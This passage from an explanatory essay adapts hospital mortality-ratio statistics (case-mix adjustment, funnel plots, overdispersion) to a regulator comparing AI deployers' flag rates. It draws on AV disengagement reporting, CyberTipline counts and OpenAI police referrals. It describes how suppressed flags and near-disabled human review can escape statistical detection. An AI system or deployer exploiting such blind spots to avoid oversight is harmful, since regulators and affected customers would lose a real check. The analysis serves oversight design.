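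Miles also differed in difficulty. In the early years, Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, among double-parked lorries, cyclists and crowds, while Waymo did much of its Californian driving in the suburbs of Silicon Valley. Drivers have more reasons to take over during a mile in the city than during a mile on a wide suburban road, so a company could improve its rate by choosing easier streets.

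The ranking could also depend on very few events. In the reports for 2019, Baidu listed 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles and Waymo listed 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu ranked ahead, with roughly 18,000 miles per disengagement against Waymo's 13,000, but three more disengagements would have put it behind. Waymo and Cruise publicly criticised the measure in early 2020. They had an interest in doing so, but they were right that a ranking like this was little help in judging which cars were safer.

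The incentive was also perverse, because a company that made its tests safer by telling its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would publish worse figures.

California has since dropped disengagement reporting, under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a take-over only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV wanted data on performance problems rather than on cautious drivers. Commenters had pressed for the narrower requirement partly to avoid the work of reporting routine deactivations.

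The new rules also count hard braking and vehicle immobilizations, and require expanded collision reports and data on miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An immobilization is the closest of these events to an AI system's pause, and can occur only when a car is operating without a driver on board. Companies will submit operating data monthly or quarterly, though some provisions take effect later than others. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, as Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

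The narrower definition removes a lot of noise, but companies still have to decide whether a malfunction came before the take-over. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, and every component was working as designed, the company may conclude that there was nothing to report. Counting hard braking and collisions should catch some of these cases, because sensors can record both without anyone's judgment.

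An insurance regulator would face the same choice. It could count every hand-over to a human, which would penalise caution, or count only those that followed a real problem and rely on the insurers to decide what qualifies. California used a narrow count alongside other measurements that are harder to dispute. For insurers, those might be complaints, reopened claims and lawsuits.

### Reports of child abuse material

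External reports look more reliable than flags because an outside body receives them and can count them. In the United States, technology companies report child sexual abuse material through the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reporting form has a checkbox marked "Generative AI".

NCMEC received 485,000 reports of AI-related material from companies in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent about 380,000 of them, or 78%. Newspapers and politicians took the figures as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images. A ranking of companies by number of reports would have put Amazon far ahead of OpenAI, which came second with about 75,000.

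None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Bloomberg's reporters discovered in January 2026 that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for files that matched a database of known abuse images. Each report recorded a match. Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" box because the scan was part of its AI work, but readers assumed that AI had produced the images.

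Many of the matches were probably wrong, too. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The company's AI division sent an average of 84 reports a day in 2024, and Amazon sent more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that these reports included neither the file nor the digital fingerprint that had matched, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

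Amazon's enormous total therefore came from its own scanning. A developer that never checked its training data would have sent none of these reports and looked better. The total was still useful because it was so far above everyone else's that somebody should have asked why. Pfefferkorn wondered publicly about it in the summer of 2025 and asked whether NCMEC had ever called Amazon to find out.

NCMEC could have prevented part of the confusion with a better form. Pfefferkorn points out that companies tick the same box for several different things: new AI-made images, written requests for such images, attempts to upload known images to a chatbot, and known images in training data. A regulator that gave AI deployers a single box for "flag" would have the same problem. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed system, but that its reports would only be as good as the information companies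 chose to provide.

OpenAI's own figures show how a company's total can rise for reasons that have little to do with wrongdoing.

| January to June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold and the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold. Reports grew faster because each covered more than three pieces of content on average in 2024 but about one in 2025, so part of their increase reflects how OpenAI divided the material. The 2026 figures, from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, show a further rise of 69% in both counts.

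OpenAI's explanation for the first jump appeared in a December 2025 news story, *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The company said that towards the end of 2024 it had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports. It also said that it had added more ways for users to upload images and that its products had become more popular.

User growth can't have been the main reason for the increase in reports. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, which alone would have raised the number of reports from 947 to about 3,800. The rest of the increase must come from better detection, more image uploads, more abuse per user or the change in how OpenAI divided material among reports. The published totals don't show how much each of these contributed, and only more abuse per user would reflect badly on the people using ChatGPT.

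The totals also don't show how many offenders there were. OpenAI says in its report for the first half of 2025 that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that it counts the follow-up reports it files when it has more information on very serious cases. A company that reported one abuser to NCMEC and then sent three updates would add four reports to its total.

### Police referrals

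On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The post did not give the number of users or conversations, a figure for an earlier quarter, or any indication of how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

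The steps that lead to a referral provide a better denominator for the 200 than the number of ChatGPT users does. Most users never discuss violence, so dividing by all of them would produce a tiny rate that depends mainly on who uses the service.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post from April 2026, automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff review it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited set of cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

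Suppose two chat services each refer 200 cases to the police in a quarter. Investigators examined 400 cases in depth at the first service and 20,000 at the second, so the first referred half of the cases it investigated and the second referred 1%. Either the first has a much lower bar for calling the police, or its earlier checks are much better at picking out dangerous people. A regulator that had only the two identical totals wouldn't know to ask which explanation is right.

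The record behind a referral can be incomplete, too. OpenAI's post linked to news of a Brazilian farmer accused by police of discussing plans to kill his son. OpenAI had reported the case to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. A regulator could learn little from such a record about whether the AI had refused, objected or helped.

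New safeguards will soon add more events to count. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A person who has five chats ended this way would add five to a count of flagged chats but only one to a count of flagged users.

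The threshold for calling the police was already a public issue when OpenAI released its figure. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the Canadian province sued the company in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities about chats by the person who carried out the shooting. The complaint concerns a referral that OpenAI did not make, which no count of referrals would include.

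To find such cases, a regulator would need to know how many cases OpenAI investigated and decided not to refer, and to read some of them. OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but OpenAI has not said which numbers it will contain. If a report gives only the number of referrals and that number has doubled, readers won't know whether more users were planning violence, OpenAI had become better at spotting them, or the lawsuit had made it quicker to call the police.

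## Adjusting for differences in the work, as hospital comparisons do

Even if the regulator counts Alder's and Birch's flags in the same way, Birch will probably have a higher flag rate because its claims are harder. Health statisticians call the mix of work an organisation does its case-mix. If case-mix affects the rate and differs between two organisations, comparing their rates confuses the difficulty of the work with the conduct of the people doing it, a problem called confounding.

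The mix of patients can greatly affect a hospital's overall death rate. According to *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), 5.5% of patients admitted to English hospitals as emergencies died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving, compared with 0.8% of those whose admission was planned. Suppose two hospitals both have these death rates, but emergencies make up 90% of admissions at one and 40% at the other. Their overall death rates would be 5.0% and 2.7%. The first hospital would appear almost twice as deadly, even though patients with the same type of admission would be equally safe at either.

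### Calculating the expected number of flags

The usual remedy is indirect standardisation, which compares an organisation's total with the total one would expect if it had average rates on its own mix of work. A regulator of AI deployers would first sort all tasks into types and calculate the peer group's average flag rate for each type. It would then multiply each rate by the number of such tasks that a deployer handled, and add up the results to get the expected number of flags, E. If the deployer handled n₁ tasks of the first type, n₂ of the second and so on, and the peer group's rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

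E = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

The standardised ratio is the number of flags the deployer recorded, O, divided by E. A ratio of 1 means the deployer recorded as many flags as an average company would have on the same work.

In the invented example below, the peer group's systems flag 0.2% of routine tasks and 4% of high-risk ones.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90,000 | 50,000 |
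| High-risk tasks | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected flags on routine tasks | 180 | 100 |
| Expected flags on high-risk tasks | 400 | 2,000 |
| Total expected flags (E) | 580 | 2,100 |
| Recorded flags (O) | 870 | 2,100 |
| Flag rate before adjustment | 0.87% | 2.10% |
| Standardised ratio (O/E) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

B's flag rate is more than twice A's, but A stands out after adjusting for the work each does. A recorded 50% more flags than expected for its work, while B recorded exactly the number expected.

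B's ratio of 1.0 shows only that B is average, not that it behaves well. If every company in the peer group had suppressed nine tenths of its flags, the expected numbers would be a tenth as large and all the ratios would still be close to 1.

### How England's hospital ratios work

England has two well-known ratios of this kind. Researchers developed the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR) in 1999, and the company Dr Foster, now Telstra Health UK, has published it since 2001. The National Health Service (NHS) has published its own Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) since 2011. Both cover NHS trusts, which each run one or more hospitals.

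Two types of task were enough for deployers A and B, but patients differ in too many ways to sort into a few groups. Both ratios therefore use logistic regression, which estimates the chance of an event from several characteristics. It gives each patient a probability of dying, and the expected number of deaths is the sum of these probabilities. Three patients with chances of 2%, 10% and 30% would add 0.42 expected deaths to a trust's total.

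NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2024) describes 144 separate models, one for each group of diagnoses, so age, for example, can have a different effect for pneumonia patients than for patients with broken hips. According to HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), the models are fitted to three years of data, but each trust's ratio covers only one year.

| | HSMR | SHMI |
|---|---|---|
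| Deaths counted | In hospital | In hospital or within 30 days of discharge |
| Diagnoses covered | 56 groups, accounting for about 80% of hospital deaths; 41 groups in the current version | 144 groups |
| Factors in the model | Age, sex, main diagnosis, emergency or planned admission, other illnesses, deprivation, earlier emergency admissions, palliative care (since dropped); frailty (since added) | Age, sex, main diagnosis, emergency or planned admission, other illnesses, month and year, birthweight for newborns |

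Both ratios are usually multiplied by 100, so an average trust scores 100.

NHS England warns in *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* that the indicator is not a direct measure of the quality of care, and that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths. Likewise, deployer A's 290 extra flags are not a count of acts of misconduct.

### Differences that nobody recorded

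A model can adjust only for what is in the data. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* cautions that if a trust treats an unusually high proportion of seriously ill patients with a particular condition, the expected number of deaths will not reflect this. The Dutch version of the HSMR includes a factor for the severity of the main diagnosis. In Statistics Netherlands' *Evaluation of the HSMR 2024 model*, this factor explained deaths better than any other, including age, so a model without it could miss much of the difference in risk between patients.

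The same would happen with AI. Suppose two insurers both label claims "water damage, commercial building", but one mostly gets burst pipes and the other mostly gets disputes about whether the owner neglected the roof for 20 years. The regulator would expect the same flag rate from both, and the second insurer would look suspicious because it took on difficult customers.

Repeated work can cause a similar problem. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) studied six Dutch hospitals over five years. Patients admitted only once had a ratio of 127, while those admitted more than 20 times had a ratio of 35. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a patient must survive 20 admissions to have a 21st. When the researchers compared first admissions with second admissions, third admissions and so on, the ratios stayed between 90 and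 99. But one hospital averaged twice as many readmissions per patient as two of the others, and the model did not reflect this difference.

For an AI deployer, the equivalent might be a system that processes invoices from the same 500 suppliers every month. After the first few months, it would have few reasons to pause or flag an invoice. A competitor's system that handles new suppliers every week would flag more often, even though both deployers record the work as invoice processing.

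### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment usually makes comparisons fairer even when it is incomplete, but it can also make them worse. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) describe how in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*. An adjustment model assumes that a factor such as emergency admission adds the same risk at every hospital. If the factor means different things in different hospitals, that assumption can be wrong, and the adjustment then misleads. Statisticians call this mistaken assumption the constant risk fallacy.

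Uneven record-keeping can make an adjusted comparison less fair than an unadjusted one. Mohammed and colleagues imagine two hospitals that each admit 7,000 equally ill patients a year, of whom 1,500 die. One hospital fully records its patients' other illnesses, and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 100, meaning that as many patients died as expected. The other leaves many of these illnesses out, so its patients look healthier than they are and the model predicts only 743 deaths. Its ratio is therefore 202, which makes it look twice as deadly as the first hospital even though the same share of patients died at both.

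An honest AI deployer could suffer in the same way. Suppose a company has the same work as deployer A and records 580 flags, exactly the expected number. If its staff mislabel half of its high-risk tasks as routine, the expected number drops to 390 and the ratio of recorded to expected flags rises from 1 to 1.49, which makes the company look almost exactly like A.

Adjusting for a factor can also distort the comparison even when every hospital records it accurately. Some hospitals admit people with fairly minor complaints as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. Emergency admission counts as a sign of serious illness in the model, so the expected number of deaths is too high at hospitals that admit these patients, and their ratio of actual to expected deaths is too low.

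Mohammed and colleagues found signs of this at four hospitals in the English West Midlands. The share of emergency patients whose stay began and ended on the same day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. These same-day patients had a death rate of 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 per 1,000 for those who stayed longer. The hospital with the highest ratio had the smallest share of same-day patients in all three periods, and the hospital with the lowest ratio had the largest share in two of them.

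In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), the HSMR's developers Aylin, Bottle and Jarman replied that the example of the careless hospital was extreme and artificial, and that what matters is how much real ratios change. Some evidence supports them. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that leaving other illnesses out of the model moved the HSMR by more than 5 points at only 16% of trusts. The SHMI's developers also found little evidence that letting risks vary in this way would change the trusts' relative positions much.

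The error seems to be modest for a typical hospital, but a regulator looking for outliers will pay most attention to atypical hospitals, some of which will be outliers because of their records. Errors can also be severe. In August 2024 NHS England withheld the figures for the Royal Surrey trust, which had mistakenly submitted many records without any secondary diagnoses. NHS England called the resulting ratios "highly misleading".

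Changes in recording also distort comparisons over time. Jacques and colleagues calculated that the SHMI for England as a whole fell from 112 to 85 in about five years. Over roughly the same period, the share of patients recorded as having other illnesses rose from 26% to 35%, probably largely because hospitals had become better at recording them. Without adjustment for those illnesses, the ratio fell from 108 to 89, a drop about a third smaller.

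Where hospitals file their records can also affect the comparison. Some trusts now report same-day emergency care in a separate dataset that the SHMI doesn't use, and NHS England's *SHMI admission method contextual indicators* (2026) notes that this may raise their ratios. Similarly, if an insurer moved its simplest claims from the AI system to ordinary software, the claims left for the AI would be harder on average, and the AI's flag rate would rise even if nothing else changed.

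### Why two ratios may not be comparable

Even if the records were perfect and every factor meant the same thing everywhere, a regulator couldn't safely rank deployers by their standardised ratios, because each ratio compares a deployer with the average for the kind of work it does, not with another deployer.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, show the problem with two imaginary hospitals that each admit 5,000 patients and provide identical care. At both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die. The national averages are 6% and 2%, so both hospitals do better than average with urgent patients and worse with the rest.

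| | Mostly non-urgent hospital | Mostly urgent hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Observed deaths | 190 | 160 |
| Expected deaths | 140 | 260 |
| Standardised ratio | 136 | 61 |

Any given patient would have the same chance of dying in either hospital. One appears to be among the worst in the country and the other among the best only because the second has more of the patients that both are good at treating.

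The same thing could happen if two deployers used the same AI system with the same settings. Suppose the system flags 1% of routine tasks and 2% of high-risk ones, while the peer group flags 0.2% and 4%. With deployer A's mix of work, the system would produce 1,100 flags and a ratio of 1.9. With B's mix, it would produce 1,500 flags and a ratio of 0.7. If the system instead flagged every type of task 1.5 times as often as the peer group did, both ratios would be 1.5.

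Direct standardisation avoids the problem by applying each deployer's own flag rates to the same standard mix of work. If that mix were half routine and half high-risk tasks, both deployers in this example would have a rate of 1.5%. But the method needs enough tasks of every type from every deployer, which is rarely possible when there are many types. *Direct risk standardisation* reports that each of 146 English hospitals had no patients with some combinations of characteristics.

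Pouw and colleagues looked for this problem at 61 Dutch hospitals and found that it was usually small in practice. The effect of urgency on the risk of death differed between hospitals in 19 of 50 diagnosis groups, but when they recalculated each hospital's ratio as if it had the average share of urgent patients, no ratio changed by more than 5.5%. Doing the same for patients' other illnesses had larger effects, and raised one hospital's ratio from 95 to 123.

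AI deployers could easily differ more in their work than Dutch hospitals do. Urgent patients made up between 38% and 76% of admissions at the hospitals in the study. High-risk tasks might make up nearly all of the work of a system that approves bank transfers and almost none for one that recommends books. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing hospitals only with others that have a similar case-mix, such as small regional hospitals with each other. In 2024, Statistics Netherlands calculated no ratio for 5 of the 75 hospitals in its data because their case-mix was too different.

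A regulator could also look at each type of task separately, much as NHS England (2025) publishes observed and expected deaths for each diagnosis group. The identical systems above would then have the same ratios at both deployers, 5 for routine tasks and 0.5 for high-risk ones. These are more useful than either overall ratio because they suggest that the system interrupts people over trivial matters and does not flag about half of the serious ones that other systems flag.

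### Choosing factors for AI

Mohammed and colleagues suggest a test for whether a factor is likely to mislead, which is whether its recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would not change, but the number of illnesses on record might. For AI, the test is whether the recorded value would change if a different deployer handled the same task. The table applies this test to some obvious candidates. Its entries are inferences from the hospital research, since nobody appears to have tested such factors on real flag rates.

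| Factor | Why it may affect the flag rate | Could the value differ between deployers for the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Some models have strict filters for subjects such as biology | Rarely, if the regulator assigns the sector |
| Type of task | Paying a claim carries more risk than changing an address | Yes, if deployers write their own labels |
| Complexity | Harder tasks give the system more reasons to ask | Yes, if measured in tool calls; less so if measured by the amount claimed |
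| Users | Members of the public may make more improper requests than trained staff | Yes, if deployers decide who may use the system |
| Model version | Versions differ in how readily they object | Yes, but the regulator can check it against the vendor's records |
| Permissions | A system that can send money has more reasons to stop than one that only drafts letters | Yes, because the deployer sets them |
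| Threshold for a flag | A system told to ask when 95% sure asks more often than one told to ask when 50% sure | Yes, because the deployer usually sets it |

A regulator doesn't need to adjust for every factor that predicts flags, because adjusting for one that is much the same at every deployer will change little. In the Dutch model, removing patients' sex shifted hospitals' ratios by an average of only 0.11 points, because hospitals have similar proportions of men and women. Removing socio-economic status shifted them by 1.01 points, even though it was a significant predictor in fewer diagnosis groups than sex was, probably because hospitals' neighbourhoods differ more. Removing patients' other illnesses shifted them by 4.59 points, the most of any factor, but this is also one of the factors most affected by how hospitals keep their records.

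Deployers' labels for their tasks will probably cause the same difficulty. The regulator can reduce it by defining the task types itself and relabelling a sample of each deployer's tasks. It can also check how many tasks each deployer has filed as "other". NHS England's *SHMI primary diagnosis coding contextual indicators* (2026) describes a similar check on vague diagnoses. If many of a trust's patients have only a symptom recorded as their main diagnosis, the trust may have poor data or be slow to diagnose, or it may run a large assessment ward. Likewise, a deployer with many tasks under "other" could be careless or could do unusual work.

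### Settings that the deployer chooses

The last few factors in the table are harder to adjust for because they are partly the deployer's own conduct. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 insurers with the same number and kind of claims. Each insurer's AI system hands a claim to a person whenever its confidence in the answer is below a threshold set by the insurer.

| Threshold | Insurers | Flag rate | Ratio without adjusting for the threshold | Ratio after adjusting for the threshold |
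|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure | 49 | 2.0% | 1.63 | 1.0 |
| 80% sure | 49 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 50% sure | 2 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The two insurers in the bottom row have almost switched off human review. Their ratio of 0.08 stands out before adjustment but rises to 1.0 afterward, because the regulator has compared each of them only with the other. If a low threshold is the misconduct the regulator wants to find, adjusting for the threshold hides it.

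Leaving the threshold out causes a different problem, because the 49 most cautious insurers then have a ratio of 1.63, higher than deployer A's. A regulator that took high ratios as a sign of improper instructions would start by investigating these insurers, nearly half of the industry, even though their ratios are high because they are cautious.

Hospital ratios have had similar problems. Van den Bosch and colleagues used a Dutch model that adjusted for how long patients stayed in hospital. Length of stay depends partly on how ill patients are, but also on the care they receive. If a botched operation keeps a patient in hospital for three extra weeks and long stays predict death, the adjustment will raise the hospital's expected deaths, and its ratio will understate the harm from its own mistake. The English HSMR used to adjust for palliative care, the treatment of dying patients for comfort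 rather than cure. Telstra Health UK dropped this factor after a review because of "potential inconsistencies and biases", according to Barclay (2024), the company's head of statistics.

It is probably best to calculate the ratio both with and without adjusting for the threshold. The unadjusted ratio shows how often a customer's claim reaches a human, compared with similar claims elsewhere. The adjusted ratio shows whether an insurer has more or fewer flags than others with the same threshold, which could point to improper instructions or unusual customers. If an insurer's ratio is 0.08 before adjustment and 1.0 after it, the threshold explains the low rate, and the regulator can ask why the insurer chose it. If the law sets a minimum threshold, the regulator should simply check the setting.

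Model version and permissions can be treated the same way. Adjusting for the version is fair to an insurer whose vendor has just released an update that flags more often, but it would also excuse an insurer that chose a model because it never flags or refuses anything. Reporting such factors beside the ratio keeps them visible. The SHMI's model leaves out deprivation, for example, but NHS England (2025) publishes the share of each trust's patients and deaths that come from richer and poorer areas so that readers can take it into account.

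The regulator should announce which factors it will adjust for before it sees the results, because the choice can decide which deployers look bad. According to Telstra Health UK, nearly a third of trusts moved to a different performance band for the same year of care, 2022–23, when the current version of the HSMR replaced the old one, with fewer diagnosis groups and different patient factors.

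## Separating unusual deployers from chance variation

A standardised ratio of 1.5 is stronger evidence that a deployer is unusual when it is based on more flags. Deployer A in the previous section recorded 870 flags when 580 were expected. A small insurer that recorded 6 when 4 were expected would have the same ratio. If flags arise independently of one another, a company that averages 4 a year will record 6 or more by chance in about one year in five, but chance can't plausibly explain A's 290 extra flags.

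### The funnel plot

Statisticians express this difference as a z-score, which is the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the gap that chance would typically produce. Counts of independent events usually vary by about the square root of their average, so:

z = (O − E) / √E

The small insurer's score is (6 − 4)/2, or 1, and Deployer A's is 290/24.1, or about 12. HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), the English guidance on comparing hospitals and clinics, treats a score more than 2 standard deviations from the target as an "alert" and a score more than 3 away as an "alarm". If every organisation performed exactly as expected, about 5% would pass the first limit by chance and 0.2% the second.

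A funnel plot shows these limits for all organisations at once. Each organisation is a dot, with its expected count, E, on the horizontal axis and its ratio on the vertical axis. The limits lie at 1 ± 2/√E and 1 ± 3/√E, so they narrow into a funnel shape as E grows.

| Expected flags | Alert if the ratio is outside | Alarm if the ratio is outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 1.63 | 0.05 to 1.95 |
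| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| 580 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

Seaton, Barker and colleagues (2013) warn in *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?* that the plot can mislead when the expected count is either small or large. With a small count, it will probably miss truly unusual organisations. For example, a deployer with 10 expected flags and a true rate 50% higher than expected would set off an alarm in only about one year in eight. With a large count, trivial differences set off alarms. A deployer with 10,000 expected flags would set one off by recording 4% more than expected.

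### When nearly everyone looks unusual

England's hospital regulator ran into the second problem in 2003, when it graded NHS trusts partly on the share of patients who returned to hospital within 30 days of going home. Most trusts fell outside the alarm limits, some above and some below, and sorting them by type hardly helped. The highest rate, 8.1% against a national 5.5%, was at a women's hospital that may have had an open-door policy.

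Statisticians call it overdispersion when organisations vary more than chance and a few outliers can explain. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, trace it to several causes. Large numbers of cases make unimportant differences statistically significant, the adjustment for case-mix may be poor, and the quality of care may really differ. Some figures also depend mainly on an organisation's policies rather than chance, and AI flag rates would be a clear example.

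Flags may also come in clusters. Woody Caan, a former NHS manager who commented on the paper, described "nightmare shifts" in which one violent incident on a ward led to several more. Similarly, one badly scanned form could make an insurer's system flag 300 claims in an afternoon. The formula with √E would treat those as 300 separate pieces of evidence.

The usual correction accepts that ordinary organisations differ. It assumes that their true ratios spread around 1 with a standard deviation of τ (the Greek letter tau), and adds this spread to the chance variation:

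z = (O/E − 1) / √(1/E + τ²)

If τ is 0, this is the original formula. If τ is 0.3, about two thirds of ordinary deployers have true ratios between 0.7 and 1.3. Deployer A's score is then 0.5/0.303, or about 1.65, which is too low even for an alert.

The correction matters most for large deployers, because the chance term 1/E shrinks as volume grows while τ² stays the same. If τ were 0.3 and a regulator ignored it, about 68% of deployers with 580 expected flags would fall outside the alarm limits, as would 92% of those with 10,000. Nobody appears to have measured τ for AI flag rates, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But AI systems handle so many tasks that even a much smaller τ would make the uncorrected limits useless for large deployers.

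Correcting for overdispersion has large effects in practice. In *Stafford Hospital*, an article in the magazine *Significance*, 34 English hospital trusts had death rates, published in 2012, above the uncorrected limits, but only 10 were above the corrected ones. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals, several of which were outliers before the correction. Afterwards there was one alert and one hospital that did better than expected.

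### How τ decides who stands out

Deployer A's conduct and records are the same in every row of this table.

| τ | A's z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Alarm |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | Alarm |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | Alert |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | Neither |

A regulator would normally estimate τ from the same deployers that it is judging, so outliers increase the estimate, which makes them look less unusual. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reduce this problem by Winsorising the uncorrected z-scores, which means replacing, say, the top and bottom tenths with the scores at the 90th and 10th percentiles. They then average the squared scores. If chance were the only source of variation, this average would be about 1. When all deployers have the same expected count, τ² is roughly the average minus 1, divided by that count. For example, if the average is 53 and each deployer has 580 expected flags, τ² is about 52/580,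 or 0.09, so τ is about 0.3.

The form of the correction can also change which organizations fall outside the limits. A multiplicative correction widens all the limits by the same factor, so they still narrow as volume grows. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer the additive correction described above because it usually fits hospital data better. They applied both to deaths among emergency patients in 168 trusts in one quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, whose failings later led to a public inquiry, was outside the alarm limits under the additive correction but inside them under the multiplicative one.

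Michael Campbell and colleagues at the University of Sheffield also favoured the additive form in the published discussion, but they noted that the corrected limits are almost parallel lines for large hospitals, so the test is little more than a ranking. Similarly, an alert for a large AI deployer would mean only that its ratio was more than 2τ away from 1.

A large τ can also make bad practice look normal. In the previous section's example of 100 insurers, the unadjusted ratios were 1.63 for 49 of them, 0.41 for another 49 and 0.08 for the two that had almost switched off human review. The standard deviation of these ratios is about 0.6, even after Winsorising. With a τ of 0.6, the two insurers score about −1.5 and don't stand out from the others.

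Suppressed flags are especially hard to detect this way because a ratio can't fall below 0. If τ is 0.3, a deployer that records no flags at all can score no lower than −3.3. If τ is 0.34, it can never set off an alarm. Taking square roots of the ratios before calculating the scores, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues do, puts the lowest possible score roughly twice as far below 0. They illustrate the general effect with two trusts that each expect 4 adverse events. One records 1 and the other 16, a fourfold difference in each direction. Taking square roots changes their scores from −1.5 and 6 to −2 and 4. A regulator that worries about too few flags as much as too many should probably use the square roots.

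Some evidence suggests that wide limits hide real differences. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, examined about 760,000 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. They calculated a mortality ratio for each unit in each year, and only 4 of the 877 ratios were above the widest limits. Among the 671 within the narrowest limits, deaths still varied by more than chance. For two patients with the same recorded risk in two randomly chosen units, the higher odds of death were a median of 1.13 times the lower. This figure rose to 1.21 when they included units between the narrow and wide limits. Some units had high mortality ratios year after year without ever becoming outliers, though unrecorded differences between patients could partly explain this.

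*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends looking first for the missing factors that explain the variation, and using statistical correction only as a last resort. This is good advice for AI too. If thresholds explain most of the spread among insurers, the regulator should find that out before it accepts the spread as normal.

### Ratings and inspections in England

The Healthcare Commission, which regulated English hospitals until 2009, used statistical scores both to rate trusts and to decide which to inspect. Ratings needed a sharp line between success and failure, and small differences could push a trust across it. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge lost one of its three stars in 2004–05 because four too few of its 417 junior doctors had signed up to a deal on working hours.

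The Commission allowed for chance when judging some targets. A trust still achieved its MRSA target if its count of infections was less than 1 standard deviation above it, and failed if the count was more than 3 standard deviations above it. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, some of whom worked on the system, defended this allowance by arguing that a target should concern the patients' underlying risk, which the count measures only imperfectly.

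Each trust's board first declared publicly whether the trust met a set of core standards. The Commission then looked for trusts that might be hiding failures. In 2007–08 it had over 1,700 items of data from 35 bodies. It converted the relevant items into z-scores and combined them for each standard, giving less weight to items that largely repeated one another. Staff also judged how reliable the data were. The Commission then inspected the 10% of trusts with the most suspect declarations and a random sample of the rest.

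The random inspections made it possible to test the method. In 2006 inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the randomly chosen ones. Sheila Bird, a statistician at the Medical Research Council, questioned this comparison in the discussion. Inspectors checked only a few standards at each trust, choosing those that looked most doubtful at high-risk trusts and choosing at random elsewhere. The doubled rate might therefore reflect better selection of standards rather than of trusts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues conceded that this "may well be so", but replied that the data had still directed inspectors to problems.

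An AI regulator could use the same kind of random sample with few extra inspections. If it inspected 20 insurers with unusual flag rates and 10 others chosen at random, and checked the same things at all of them, it would learn whether flag rates help it choose which insurers to inspect.

Other critics objected to the statistics. Andrew Gelman of Columbia University thought statistical significance was only weakly linked to the regulator's practical goals. Nicholas Longford wanted the regulator to state how bad each kind of mistake would be and set its limits accordingly. The reply was that such formal calculations would be too much for the people who had to use the system. An AI regulator could at least decide informally whether it would rather inspect ten honest deployers or miss one dishonest one.

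### Testing many deployers at once
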